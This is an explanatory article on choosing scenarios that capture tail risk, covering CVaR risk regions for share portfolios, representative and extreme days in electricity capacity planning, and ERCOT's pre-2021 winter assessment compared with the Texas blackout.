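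The resulting four scenarios give the correct CVaR for every mix. The CVaR is 30% for the airline alone and 16% for an even split, the lowest of any mix.

By contrast, a list of four scenarios chosen to minimise the Wasserstein distance keeps the three ordinary kinds of month and the joint crash. The joint crash takes on the probability of the other two crashes, which raises its own to 3%. Every mix then appears to have a CVaR of 16%, so the software could put all the money into the airline, which has a true CVaR of 30%.

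### Two ways to build the list

The software needs a test that tells it whether a new outcome lies in the region. Fairbrother and colleagues derived an exact one for elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution and the heavier-tailed t distribution. In the simplest case, the assets have independent normal returns with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the investor cannot sell short. An outcome is then in the region if

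√(sum of the squared negative returns) ≥ z

where z is 1.645 for a tail level of 0.95. Gains do not count, because the portfolio that this outcome hurts most holds only the assets that fell, in proportion to their falls. If two assets each fall by 1.2, the left side is 1.70 and the outcome is in the region, although neither fall would be enough on its own. For correlated assets or more complicated rules, the software has to solve a small optimisation problem for each outcome.

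*Aggregation sampling* draws outcomes from the model one at a time. It keeps those in the region, merges the others into a running average, and stops when it has kept a chosen number, *n*. If this takes *N* draws, each kept scenario has a probability of 1/*N* and the average has the remaining probability. If outcomes fall outside the region with probability *a*, the expected number of draws is *n* / (1 − *a*). When *a* is 75%, 100 kept scenarios cover the region as well as 400 ordinary draws would.

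*Aggregation reduction* starts with a fixed number of draws and merges those outside the region, so the final number of scenarios varies. With the same value of a, 1,000 draws shrink to about 251 scenarios.

### Tests on British shares

Fairbrother and colleagues tested both methods on distributions fitted to the monthly returns of 90 companies in the FTSE 100 index between January 2007 and February 2015. They drew five random groups of companies for each portfolio size and prohibited short-selling. Averaged over the five groups, these shares of the scenarios fell outside the region:

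| Companies | Normal, 0.95 | Normal, 0.99 | t, 0.95 | t, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 93% | 79% | 95% |
| 10 | 56% | 82% | 66% | 91% |
| 20 | 37% | 69% | 52% | 85% |
| 30 | 27% | 58% | 44% | 81% |

The saving shrinks as the number of companies grows, because with more possible portfolios, more outcomes are among the worst for at least one of them. It is largest for heavy-tailed distributions and at the stricter tail level, where ordinary sampling works worst. Positive correlation between shares also increases the saving. With ten independent normal assets and a tail level of 0.95, only about 30% of the probability would lie outside the region, compared with 56% for the real companies.

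To test aggregation sampling, the researchers built 50 scenario lists by each method, chose the best portfolio for each list and measured how far its true CVaR exceeded the lowest achievable CVaR. They used 100 to 500 scenarios for portfolios of 5 and 10 companies at the 0.95 level, and 500 to 2,000 for 20 and 30 companies at 0.99. For lists of the same length, aggregation sampling reduced the average excess by a factor of 1.6 to 6.5 compared with ordinary sampling, and its results varied less from list to list.

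The test of aggregation reduction compared the portfolio chosen from the merged list of scenarios with the best portfolio for the original list. It used tail levels of 0.95 and 0.99 and original lists of 100, 200 or 500 scenarios, with 30 lists for each setting. At 0.95, the error was almost zero. At 0.99 with 100 scenarios, the average error was below 0.01 for normal distributions and no more than 0.02 for t distributions, in the study's units.

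Lists built by moment matching did much worse in that last setting, but not consistently. With 10 companies, four of the five groups had average errors of 0.003 or less, but the fifth averaged 0.509. With 30 companies, the errors ranged from 0.071 to 0.218. Starting with 200 scenarios reduced every error to 0.003 or less.

The researchers had no exact region for the moment-matched lists, so they used the region of a normal distribution with the same means and correlations. They suggest the errors may have occurred because this region was slightly too small or because the method merged more scenarios. Their results make the second explanation less likely. For 30 companies, merging removed about 81% of the scenarios from the t distributions but only 64% from the moment-matched lists, which had far larger errors. For five companies, it removed about 91% from the moment-matched lists, with almost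 no error. The more likely cause is that the region was too small, which could produce large errors because when the CVaR depends on one scenario out of 100, merging that scenario removes the whole tail.

Even zero error in this test means only that merging did no harm to the starting list, which may have contained no crash.

The hardest test involved 50 companies, a limit of ten holdings and a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution. To shrink the region, Fairbrother and colleagues added temporary limits, which they call ghost constraints, to keep each holding within a range around its size in the good portfolios found so far. The software then drew new scenarios, solved the problem again and tightened the limits. On a fresh sample of 100,000 scenarios, the resulting portfolios had a lower CVaR than those from aggregation sampling alone, which beat those from ordinary sampling. Testing on a fresh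 sample is essential because a ghost constraint may rule out the best portfolio.

### Keeping only what affects the best decision

Keeping the scenarios in the risk region preserves the CVaR of every permitted portfolio, including many that no investor would choose. A shorter list could cover the tail of only the best portfolio, but the investor doesn't yet know which portfolio that is. The shorter list might also omit scenarios that are harmless to the best portfolio but are the reason for rejecting another one.

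Arpón and colleagues approach this problem through effective scenarios, a concept from Rahimian, Bayraksan and Homem-de-Mello. A scenario is effective if removing it changes the lowest achievable CVaR. CVaR equals the highest expected loss obtainable by reweighting the scenarios without increasing any probability by more than a factor of 1/(1 − β). Removing a scenario means fixing its weight at zero in this reweighting.

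Their method first looks for ineffective scenarios and discards them. It then picks a smaller set of the remaining scenarios that is as close as possible to the original distribution. They tested it on CVaR versions of standard problems in which the planner makes one decision before the uncertainty resolves and another afterwards. It typically performed well, and sometimes gave a much more accurate solution than traditional methods with the same number of scenarios.

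In the two-stock example, the joint crash is effective, because removing it lowers the best CVaR from 16% to 14%. The two single-stock crashes are ineffective, even together, because the best CVaR stays at 16% without them. But if the investor discards both, every mix appears equally good, so the software could choose the airline alone instead of an even split. The tie is exact because the joint crash hits both stocks equally, but the example shows that discarding scenarios can leave the lowest achievable risk unchanged and still remove the information needed to find a portfolio that achieves it.

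Other methods alternate between choosing scenarios and solving the problem. *Problem-driven scenario generation* describes an earlier algorithm that solves the problem with a subset of scenarios, checks which ones fall in the tail, updates the subset and repeats until it finds the solution for the full set. The algorithm works for any distribution, but only when the risk measure is CVaR. Zhuang and colleagues also propose an iterative method for CVaR problems.

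### What the investor has to know first

The risk region depends on the distribution of returns, the permitted portfolios and how outcomes turn into losses. Nobody can write it down exactly except in a few convenient cases. Fairbrother and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, using an approximate region that misses part of a portfolio's tail can only lower the portfolio's calculated CVaR, so any resulting error makes the portfolio look safer than it is.

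A cautious alternative is a larger region that certainly contains the exact one. If there is more than a 5% chance that every asset does worse than in a given outcome, any portfolio without short positions has more than a 5% chance of losing more than it would in that outcome. The outcome therefore cannot be among the worst 5% and can safely merge with others. This rule doesn't require an elliptical distribution, but it lets fewer outcomes merge. In the two-stock example, with a 1% threshold, it would keep the 17 months in which both stocks slip, because only the joint crash is worse for both. In simulations with moderately correlated assets, the rule allowed little merging beyond about 15 assets, whereas the exact region remained useful with 40.

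Using the correct region also does not fix a poor model of returns. The British data cover 98 months, so the worst 1% amounts to about one month. The rest of the tail comes from the normal, t or skewed distribution the researchers chose. They say they wanted realistic test cases and were not trying to predict future returns accurately.

A list built for one user can mislead another, as with the town and the ferry operator. *Problem-driven scenario generation* warns that merging generally preserves only tail risk, and recommends the methods for problems that involve nothing else, except expected values when losses are linear. The four-scenario list for the airline and the oil producer gives the correct CVaR for every mix. But a pensioner who holds equal amounts of both and wants to know how often to expect a losing month would get 3% from that list, instead of the 20% given by the original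 100 months. Representing the merged months with several scenarios instead of one would reduce this error but would make the list longer.

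## Typical days in electricity planning

An investor knows the permitted portfolios before looking for the scenarios that would hurt them. Electricity planners have a harder task, because the worst days for a power system depend on its power plants, lines and storage, which are exactly what the planners are trying to choose. Their software, a capacity expansion model, looks for the mix that minimises

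construction cost + operating cost over all hours

Operating cost usually includes a penalty for unserved energy (also called lost load), which is demand that the system fails to meet.

A year has 8,760 hours, and planners would like to use decades of weather data because weather varies so much between years. *Reducing climate risk in energy system planning* (Hilbers, Brayshaw and Gandy, 2022) reports that planning a simplified six-region system over three years of data took about 17 hours, and estimates that 30 years of data would take more than a year. Planners therefore usually replace the full record with a few representative days, also called typical days. Here the weather record is the ensemble, and the representative days are the short list of scenarios.

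### How a year becomes a few days

*The Pareto-Optimal Temporal Aggregation of Energy System Models* (Hoffmann, Kotzur and Stolten, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Planners rescale each series, such as demand or wind, so that series with large numbers don't dominate the comparison. They list each day's values, 24 for each series, and cluster similar days into groups. They represent each group by its hour-by-hour average or by a real day near its centre. They then convert this day back to the original units and weight it by the size of the group, so a day that represents 40 days counts 40 times in the operating cost.

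Suppose one group contains ten winter days. This invented example shows the situation at 6 p.m.:

| Day | Demand (GW) | Wind power (GW) | Gas plants needed (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary days | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| One cold, still day | 58 | 1 | 57 |
| Average of all ten | 50.8 | 9.1 | 41.7 |

A planner who uses the average day builds 41.7 GW of gas plants and is 15.3 GW short on the cold, still evening. The shortfall arises because averaging understates that evening's demand by 7.2 GW and overstates its wind power by 8.1 GW. Using the most central real day would leave a slightly larger shortfall here, because that day is one of the nine ordinary ones.

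Averaging also smooths out changes within a day. If wind supplies 20 GW in the morning and none in the afternoon on one day, and the reverse on another, the average is a steady 10 GW. A system designed for that average appears to need little storage or backup. Using a real day instead preserves the swing, which may be why real days often do better than averaged ones in experiments.

Zhang, Sharifnia and Tindemans (2025), in *Feedback Enhancement of Time Series Aggregation for Power System Expansion Planning*, set out a proof that average days never overstate the cost of running a given system. The proof averages the cheapest schedules for the days in a group. If the model's constraints are linear, the result is a workable schedule for the average day. If each extra unit of output also costs at least as much as the one before, that schedule costs no more than the original ones did on average.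 The proof ignores links between days, such as stored energy. By contrast, using real days to represent groups sometimes made the total cost too high and sometimes too low in a test by Hoffmann and colleagues on a self-sufficient building.

Hoffmann and colleagues also built typical days that keep more of the extremes. For a group of ten days, they sort all 240 hourly values of a series, average them in batches of ten, and arrange the 24 averages so that the hours rank from highest to lowest as they do in the group's average day. Eight such days reproduced a year's distribution of electricity demand almost perfectly. However, the method treats each series separately, so high demand and low wind may not coincide as they did in reality.

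### Finding the days that break a plan

Planners often add extreme days by hand, such as the day of highest demand. In *Extreme events in time series aggregation*, Teichgraeber, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2020) tested this practice on a model of a home with solar panels, a battery, a heat pump and an electric heater. They reduced a year of data to five average days and varied the size of the grid connection from zero to 120% of what the best design would use.

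When the design left out extreme days, the equipment was too small to supply the home all year. Adding the days with the highest electricity demand, the highest heat demand and the least sunshine produced a workable design only when the grid connection was above 100%.

They therefore used the optimiser to find the remaining problem days. They added a very expensive imaginary energy supply (a slack variable) to the model and ran the design through all 365 days. The model used this supply only when the real equipment could not meet demand. They then added the day with the largest shortfall to the list, redesigned the system and repeated the process until no shortfall remained.

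Including extreme days improved accuracy by between 3% and more than 75%, depending on how constrained the system was. The home's energy cost about €2,900 a year with a full grid connection and €44,000 with none. In the off-grid case, the whole cost was for equipment, and a handful of extreme days determined its size. Increasing the number of average days from five to nine still left that equipment far too small. Once the extreme days were included, the four additional average days made no difference to the design.

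Hilbers and colleagues tested a related method on their six-region system, which has power plants, wind farms, storage and transmission lines. The system uses demand data from Germany, France and the UK, and wind data from Germany, Spain and the UK. They first design a system from ordinary representative days and simulate it over the full record. They then rank the days by generation cost, which includes £6,000 for each megawatt-hour of unserved energy. In a second round of planning, they use half of the representative days for the costliest 5% of days. When three years are reduced to 30 representative days, 15 represent about 55 costly days and the other 15 represent the remaining 1,040.

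The researchers compared six schemes on 40 three-year series, which they made by drawing years at random from a record covering 1980 to 2017:

| Scheme | Unserved energy |
|---|---|
| Average days | Up to 1.5% of demand |
| Real days | Less than half as much |
| Real days, plus each region's days of highest demand and lowest wind | No improvement on real days alone |
| Real days, with more detail for days with unserved energy | Much lower |
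| Real days, with more detail for the costliest days | Similar to the scheme above |
| The same, but also grouping days by how the system used storage | Also much lower, with a better estimate of storage needs |

The researchers calculate that each 0.01% of unserved energy adds about 1% to the system's cost. At that rate, leaving 1.5% of demand unserved would cost more than building and running the whole system. Adding the days of highest demand and lowest wind probably did not help because those days are not always difficult. The day of highest demand may be windy, or stored and imported energy may cover the peak.

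A longer test reduced 30 years to 120 representative days. Systems planned with the scheme that also grouped days by storage use left about one-twentieth as much energy demand unmet as systems planned with average days. They also had 30% more baseload capacity (plants that are expensive to build but cheap to run), 17% more storage and 11% more transmission, but 22% less wind and 5% less peaking capacity. Planning with average days therefore led to the wrong mix as well as to shortages, probably because averaging made wind power look more dependable than it was.

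The better scheme raised the average computing time from 16 to 33 hours. The factor of 20 overstates the benefit of focusing on costly days, because the better scheme also used real days instead of average ones. The researchers measured shortages in the same weather they had used to choose the days, so the result doesn't show how the systems would perform in a worse winter.

### How a 2% error can hide a blackout

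Other results suggest that 14 days of data may be enough. *Capturing Chronology and Extreme Values of Representative Days* (Moradi-Sepahvand and Tindemans, 2023) tested 14 representative days on a small standard network, using Dutch demand and wind data from 2019. Using only those days cut the computing time from 13.5 hours to less than five minutes, and the resulting plan cost only 2% more than the best one.

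The method always includes the day with the highest net load, which is demand minus renewable output. A plan based on the same number of representative hours, but chosen by a method that did not protect extremes, failed to meet demand. The test covered only one year, so it may not have included a severe winter.

A small error in total cost can hide large shortages because the money saved by building too little offsets much of the cost of the shortages. Suppose the best plan costs €10 billion a year, and another plan saves €500 million by leaving out 5 GW of gas plants that cost €100,000 per megawatt a year. If the missing plants are needed at full power for 28 hours, 140 GWh of demand goes unserved. At €5,000 per megawatt-hour, and ignoring the fuel saved, that costs €700 million. The net error is €200 million, or 2%, the same as for a plan that wasted €200 million on surplus wind turbines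 but had no blackouts.

The choice of error measure can conceal even more. Many studies compare the cost predicted by the reduced model with the true minimum cost. Zhang and colleagues warn that this difference can be misleadingly small when the reduced model underestimates the cost of running its own plan. Suppose the best plan costs 100, and the reduced model predicts a cost of 99 for a plan that really costs 115. The prediction is within 1% of the true minimum, but the plan costs 15% more than the best one. Hoffmann and colleagues report that their method ran about 100 times faster than the full model with a cost deviation within 2%, but the 2% figure also compares a predicted cost with the true minimum.

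### Error guarantees and feedback from the model

Planners can calculate an upper limit on the error without knowing the best plan. In the example above, the best plan costs at most 115, because a plan with that cost already exists. If the reduced model uses average days, the best plan costs at least 99, because average days never overstate costs. The chosen plan therefore costs at most 16 more than the best plan. Zhang and colleagues prove this limit for models that meet the conditions of the earlier proof.

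They then examined what causes the gap, using a 24-node test network and Dutch data from 2019. A few representative days accounted for most of it. The poorly represented days were mainly in autumn and winter, but their demand and wind did not differ unusually from those of their representative days. When demand is high, the system runs close to its limits, and a small discrepancy can be very costly. Increasing the number of representative days from 20 to 40 reduced the total error but left it just as unevenly distributed.

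Their remedy is to find the representative day with the largest cost error, split the group of days it represents in two, and plan again. This gave better plans than ordinary clustering with the same number of representative days, especially when that number was small. Each round requires simulating the full year, which took about six minutes, compared with nine hours to solve the full planning problem.

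*What Are We Clustering For?* (Santosuosso, Klinz and Wogrin, 2025) extended the guarantee to models with storage and yes-or-no building decisions. The guarantee holds for any clustering method that keeps the hours in order. The paper's algorithm adds representative periods until the upper and lower limits on the cost are within 1% of each other. For the standard version of the model, the algorithm was 24% faster than solving the full model on the largest problem but 8% slower on the smallest.

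Santosuosso and colleagues caution that limits on total cost don't readily translate into limits on individual costs or investments. They propose an additional calculation that finds the highest and lowest values of any chosen quantity among plans whose total cost stays within the limits, and they demonstrate it on the size of a storage unit. Planners could apply it to unserved energy to find the worst shortage that the guarantee allows.

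*Unlocking the Informational Value of Marginal Costs for Exact Time Series Aggregation* (Santosuosso and Wogrin, 2026) groups consecutive hours by marginal cost, the cost of meeting a little more demand. In one example, the marginal cost is €50 per megawatt-hour while the thermal plant has spare capacity and €100,000 when demand goes unserved, so the method keeps hours of shortage apart from ordinary hours. With 386 groups instead of 8,760 hours, it found a plan within 0.01% of the lowest possible cost. For a system with 750 generators and 750 storage units, the faster version of the algorithm took 102 minutes, compared with 433 for the full model.

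The true marginal costs are unknown until someone solves the full problem, so the algorithm estimates them from a sample that starts with one random day per month. This sample will probably miss a single crisis day, but the algorithm also tests each plan on the full year, which reveals the extra cost. The faster version then samples the days with the largest errors in estimated marginal cost.

The amount of unserved energy that a cost guarantee can miss depends partly on the penalty for each megawatt-hour. Santosuosso and colleagues used €5,000 in the 2025 study. In a system that costs €10 billion, a 1% gap would then equal the penalty for 20 GWh of unserved energy. With the 2026 study's penalty of €100,000 and gap of 0.01%, it would equal the penalty for only 10 MWh. In both cases, the guarantee could miss more unserved energy if savings on construction offset some of the penalty.

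### Hull days and invented worst cases

Planners can keep the days at the outer edges of the data instead of typical days. *Stochastic Programming for Energy Models* (Kremer, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft, studies methods that look for a hull, which is a set of days from which every other day can be formed as a weighted mix. Kremer proves that, in models with no links between periods, a system that can meet demand on every hull day can also meet it on the other days by mixing the hull days' schedules in the same proportions.

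In small tests with a valid hull, the method came close to the lowest cost with few representative days, largely because it avoided lost load. In a European model with a high share of renewables, the algorithm had trouble finding a hull, probably because of the number of dimensions. Even in the six-region model of Hilbers and colleagues, the most detailed scheme uses 216 numbers to describe each day, so most days are extreme in some respect and few are mixes of others. Risk regions have a similar weakness when a portfolio can include many companies.

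Planners can also invent a worst-case day. Suppose demand is 60 GW in an hour when wind farms run at 40% of capacity, and 40 GW in an hour when they run at 10%. Combining the highest demand with the lowest wind gives 60 GW and 10%, which may be far worse than anything that has happened. *Impact of Considering Artificial Worst-Case Scenarios Within Clustering Algorithms* (Novosel, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, uses a milder combination. It takes the lowest ratio of wind to demand in any real hour and scales it up to the peak demand, which gives 60 GW and 15%, still harsher than either real hour.

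Novosel's most successful method moves a quarter of the group averages towards such worst cases. It needed far fewer representative days than standard methods to come close to the plan from the full data. But Teichgraeber and colleagues found invented days too conservative for their home energy system, and Kremer found that adding extreme periods greatly reduced lost load in small cases but did not always lower the cost in the European model.

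### The price of including extremes

Giving an extreme day too much weight leads to overbuilding. In the six-region model, a megawatt of peaking capacity costs £100,000 a year, plus £35 for each megawatt-hour it generates. With unserved energy priced at £6,000 per megawatt-hour, the plant is worth building only if it prevents more than about 17 hours of shortage a year, so the cheapest plan accepts some rare shortages. Suppose one cold, still day a year would bring five hours of shortage. At its true weight of one, that day does not justify the plant, but if it represents a group of ten days, the software counts 50 hours of shortage and builds it. The method of Moradi-Sepahvand and Tindemans carries this risk because the extreme day replaces the average of its group and takes on the whole group's weight.

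Some planners give extreme days a weight of zero. The system must still meet demand on those days, but their operating costs do not count towards the total. Teichgraeber and colleagues found that the choice between a weight of zero and a weight of one day changed the total cost by less than 0.1%. But a weight of zero works only if the model does not allow shortages. If the model instead assigns shortages a cost, that cost is multiplied by zero and the day has no effect. Ruling out shortages can be expensive, because the system must then cover the worst day on record even if such a day comes once in 30 years.

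The choice of extreme days also depends on the design. For a system that runs entirely on gas, the hardest day is the one with the highest demand. With more wind power, it may be a mild day with no wind, and with large batteries it may be the fourth day of a calm spell. In the home energy system, one selection method added three extreme days when the grid connection was at 120% and five when it was at 40% or less.

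Adding the extreme days for one design changes the design, which may then have shortages on other days. Teichgraeber and colleagues therefore repeat the search until no shortages remain. Hilbers and colleagues found that further rounds added little in their system, but they warn that this may not hold elsewhere. A risk region covering every permitted system would avoid the repetition, but planners would have to know in advance which days are worst for each system.

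Separate representative days can also hide a long spell of bad weather. If a model treats a windless week as seven unconnected days, it cannot show that the batteries had no chance to recharge. Hilbers and colleagues therefore assign a representative day to every date in the record and track stored energy from one date to the next. Moradi-Sepahvand and Tindemans do much the same, but group consecutive dates with the same representative day into one block. Their 14 representative days became 288 blocks over the year.

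Even the full weather record leaves out some causes of blackouts. In both of their models, Santosuosso and colleagues assume that thermal plants are fully available in every hour. Cold weather can therefore raise demand in these models but cannot disable gas plants the way it did in Texas in February 2021.

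## The Texas winter assessment before the 2021 blackout

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages the grid that serves about 90% of the state. In November 2020 it published its *Seasonal Assessment of Resource Adequacy* for the coming winter. ERCOT calculated the reserve at the hour of highest demand by subtracting demand and power plant outages from the capacity it expected to have, about 82,500 MW. It did this for a handful of scenarios and gave none of them a probability.

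The base case assumed average winter weather. Its outage figure came from winter records since 2017, according to S&P Global's *ERCOT expects sufficient resources for the coming winter and spring* (2020). The worst case assumed more outages and the kind of demand Texas saw in the cold of 2011.

| | Base case (MW) | Worst case (MW) | February 2021 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 57,699 | 67,208 | About 76,800 |
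| Outages of thermal plants | 8,616 | 13,953 | More than 26,200 |
| Reserve | About 16,200 | 1,352 | −28,345 |

The last column shows what happened three months later. Its demand figure is an estimate of what Texans would have used without blackouts, and the other two figures are for the worst hour, on 16 February.

ERCOT presented the assessment as good news. Pete Warnken, its manager of resource adequacy, said staff had studied both normal and extreme conditions and believed there was enough generation. An analyst quoted by S&P Global expected little upward pressure on prices because reserves were so large. Yet the worst case already left an uncomfortably small reserve. In its current reports, ERCOT treats a reserve below 1,500 MW as a sign that it may have to cut off customers.

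The power cuts began at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February 2021. They peaked at 20,000 MW that evening and lasted nearly three days, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days. The inquiry put the death toll at at least 210, mostly from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Dallas Express gives a later figure of 246.

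The shortfall of 28,345 MW is larger than the cuts, probably because it is the gap between supply and what people would have used, and some customers had already lost power when lines came down. Outage figures for the storm also vary. ERCOT counted 52,037 MW out of service at 8 a.m. on 16 February, but it used the plants' maximum ratings, which overstates the loss from wind and solar. FERC and NERC used expected output instead and found an average of 34,000 MW unavailable over two days. The 26,200 MW in the table covers only forced outages at thermal plants, but it is still nearly twice the worst case.

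### Low wind in a scenario of its own

The November assessment also included a low-wind scenario, which reduced supply by 5,279 MW. This looked harmless on its own because it still left a reserve of about 10,900 MW in the base case. In the worst case, however, the same reduction would turn the reserve of 1,352 MW into a shortage of 3,927 MW. Readers could have calculated this shortage from the published figures, but no scenario showed it.

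Assessing the scenarios separately is reasonable if they are very unlikely to occur together. If extreme demand, extreme outages and low wind each occur in one winter in 20 and are independent, all three coincide once in 8,000 winters. Now suppose that one winter in 20 brings a severe freeze, which gives each of the three an independent 80% chance of occurring, and that in other winters each has a chance of about 1%. Each still occurs in roughly one winter in 20, so the three separate scenarios would look the same as before, but all three now coincide about once in 39 winters.

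Texas is much closer to the second case. *Feb. 2021 Electricity Blackouts and Natural Gas Shortages in Texas* (Mann, Biegel and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 60% of Texas homes have electric heating, so demand climbs as the temperature drops. In February 2021, the cold also froze power plants, wind turbines and gas wells. FERC and NERC attributed 44% of generator failures across Texas and its neighbours to freezing and 31% to fuel problems, mostly a lack of gas. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell to less than half its January average. The blackouts then worsened the gas shortage by cutting power to facilities that supplied the power plants. Experts interviewed for *How El Niño Could Affect ERCOT This Winter* (Trapnell, 2026) still consider the combination of surging demand and failing supply the grid's main winter risk.

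ERCOT's worst case partly accounted for common causes. It raised demand and outages together, and the extra outages allowed for gas shortages during extreme cold. But it left out a drop in wind output and allowed for far too few failures.

NERC's *Winter Reliability Assessment* (2020), which covered the same winter, did combine extreme demand, weather-related outages and low wind in a single risk scenario for Texas, and it concludes that emergency measures might be necessary. It defines low wind as the fifth percentile of output during the hours when demand net of wind was highest over the previous five winters. This was a realistic assumption, since one in 20 of those hours had even less wind. But the first highlight on the Texas page is that ERCOT "anticipates no reliability issues for the upcoming winter season", so a reader who stopped there would have missed the warning.

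### What three winters of data could not show

Combining the scenarios would have revealed a shortage, but only about one-seventh of the real one. Most of the error was in the scenarios' inputs. The gap between the worst case and the worst hour was about 29,700 MW. Additional thermal outages account for at least 12,200 MW of it, and higher demand for up to 9,600 MW. Rearranging the published figures would not have revealed the additional outages or the higher demand.

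*ERCOT Analyzes Electric Supply For Upcoming Fall And Winter Seasons* (San Marcos Corridor News, 2020), a reprinted ERCOT release, explains that the extreme outage figure drew on outage records since 2017 and on a cold spell in January 2018. Those records covered three winters. The cold spell was a misleading guide because the grid lost only 1,523 MW in 2018, compared with 29,729 MW in 2011, according to a letter to Congress from ERCOT's chief executive (Magness, 2021, *Response to Post-Hearing Questions*).

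The difference gave ERCOT reason for optimism. The 2011 and 2018 cold spells were similar in temperature and length, and Magness credits the improvement to better protection of power plants after 2011. But the 2021 storm was much colder and lasted far longer, and the protection that had worked in 2018 was inadequate. The temperature in Dallas fell to −2°F (−19°C), compared with 13°F (−11°C) in 2011.

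It's unclear how much a longer record would have helped. If ERCOT had used the 29,729 MW lost in 2011, its worst case would have shown a shortage of about 14,400 MW. However, the 29,729 MW may add up failures over several days. FERC and NERC put unplanned outages in 2011 at 14,702 MW, across a wider region, and the comparable figure for 2021 at 65,622 MW. By that count, the 2011 outages were only slightly larger than the 13,953 MW ERCOT had already assumed.

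Short records usually miss rare storms. If a storm like this one comes once in 100 years, as ERCOT suggested afterwards, a three-winter record has a 3% chance of including one, and a ten-winter record has just under a 10% chance.

The demand figure is harder to excuse, because the supposedly extreme peak of 67,208 MW was only 2% above the winter record of 65,915 MW, set in January 2018. On the evening of 14 February, before any cuts, Texans used 69,871 MW. Cold was also already known to disable power plants. The 2021 storm was the fourth in ten years to endanger the grid in the region, and generator outages had caused an emergency every time, though no earlier case on record was on this scale.

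### Harsher scenarios, then probabilities

The first change was to the scenarios. ERCOT (2021) announced more extreme ones in March, five weeks after the blackout. One summer scenario combined extremes that ERCOT had previously kept separate: very high demand, very high plant outages, and low wind and solar output. It showed a shortfall of 14,584 MW (S&P Global, 2021). ERCOT put the chance of such combinations at less than 1%, according to T&D World's *ERCOT predicts record Texas electricity demand for summer*.

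ERCOT was slower to change the numbers in its scenarios. S&P Global (2021) found that ERCOT might have needed rotating blackouts in four of the nine scenarios for the winter of 2021–22. But the highest demand in any of them was 72,772 MW, about 4,000 MW below the estimate for the February 2021 storm. According to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas grid vulnerable to blackouts during severe winter weather* (2021), ERCOT was still using weather from 2011. ABC13 reported that the worst scenario for outages assumed between 10,000 and 19,000 MW, although outages had averaged 34,000 MW for two days during the February storm.

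Part of the reason is that ERCOT (2021) left the second half of February 2021 out of the data behind its outage figures. The rationale was that new state rules required plants to prepare for winter, so past failures would overstate future ones. This has some merit, since plants performed well in 2018 after the failures of 2011, but the same reasoning had failed in February 2021. A more cautious assessment would have shown the scenario with and without the new preparations.

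Andrew Dessler, an atmospheric scientist at Texas A&M University, objected to the demand figures in one of the assessments that followed the storm. In Texas Standard's *Extreme winter weather still threatens Texas’ electric grid, ERCOT assessment finds*, he put the chance of demand exceeding ERCOT's extreme scenario at 10%. Readers could not tell from ERCOT's format whether "extreme" meant one winter in ten or one in 1,000.

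In December 2023 ERCOT began publishing hourly probabilities, according to Click2Houston's *This is when ERCOT predicts we could see rolling blackouts* (2024). The highest for January 2024 was 16.77%, at 8 a.m. For February 2025, ERCOT (2025) put the peak probability of an energy emergency at 2.14%.

ERCOT's *Monthly Outlook for Resource Adequacy (MORA)* (2025) for February 2026 uses a model that simulates the month's day of highest demand 10,000 times. When a simulation includes a winter storm, the storm changes both demand and outages for the whole day, so the model now includes their common cause. ERCOT then counts how often the reserve falls below two thresholds in each hour. In the riskiest hour, ending at 8 a.m., the reserve had a 1.13% chance of falling below 2,500 MW, which signals an emergency, and a 0.97% chance of falling below 1,500 MW, which signals controlled blackouts.

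Those two probabilities correspond to about 113 emergencies in 10,000 simulations, 97 of which passed the threshold for blackouts. The small difference shows that when reserves run low in the model, they usually run very low, but the table does not show how low.

ERCOT partly makes up for this with a separate analysis that assumes a severe storm and raises demand in steps from 81,700 to 96,700 MW. At the top of that range, the chance of blackouts is 54.3%, although ERCOT puts the chance of demand getting that high at well under 1%. This is useful because it shows readers what the rare case might look like, but it still gives only the probability of blackouts, not their size or length.

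ERCOT's range of demand estimates has also become more realistic. Texas RE, the state's grid reliability monitor, reported that demand in the winter of 2024–25 peaked at 80,376 MW, about 10,800 MW below ERCOT's extreme estimate. In 2021, demand had passed the extreme estimate before the blackouts started.

Simplification continues after publication, however. ERCOT describes the risk as low whenever the probability of an emergency is 10% or less, so "low" can mean 1% or 9%. In *Texas grid operator sees calmer winter, low blackout risk this season*, Jankowski reported a chance of about 1% for rolling blackouts in the winter of 2025–26 and reminded readers of the 2021 freeze.

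### Measures of how bad a blackout would be

Australia's reliability standard accounts for the size of shortfalls by using expected unserved energy, an average over many simulations. But this average can hide a rare catastrophe. Suppose a storm on the scale of the one in Texas forces a grid to cut 20,000 MW for three days once a century. The unserved energy is 1.44 million MWh, but it averages only 14,400 MWh a year. A grid that cut 20,000 MW for 43 minutes every year would have the same average, though outages that short would not leave people freezing.

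Boland, Fresacher and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of Reliability Risk for the Australian Energy Sector*, set out a way to build alternatives. If X_t is demand minus available supply at time t, a measure has the form

R(τ(σ(X_t)))

apart from an adjustment that makes it zero when X_t is always zero. The function σ determines how much a shortage counts at each moment, τ condenses the whole period into one number, and R condenses the many simulated periods into one number. Expected unserved energy ignores surpluses, adds up the shortages and takes the mean. Changing one of these steps produces a different measure:

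| Measure | Within each simulation | Across simulations | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected unserved energy | Total shortage | Mean | Rare, very large blackouts |
| CVaR | Total shortage | Mean of the worst cases | The shape of the tail and its most extreme values |
| Expected maximum | Largest shortage | Mean | How long and how often power fails |
| Outage duration | Total time with a shortage | Mean | How many people lose power |
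| Outage frequency | Number of outages | Mean | Whether they last minutes or days |

In the invented example, the CVaR over the worst 1% of years is 1.44 million MWh for the grid with the storm, which clearly separates it from the grid with the annual cut. The expected maximum is less useful because it averages each year's largest shortage across all years. For the grid with the storm, that shortage is 20,000 MW in one year out of 100 and zero in the others, so the mean is 200 MW. A better choice would be the probability that the largest shortage exceeds a threshold such as 10,000 MW, which Boland and colleagues also include among their options. This probability is 1% for the grid with the storm and 100% for the grid with the annual cut, but it doesn't reflect how long the shortages last, so it needs a measure of duration beside it.

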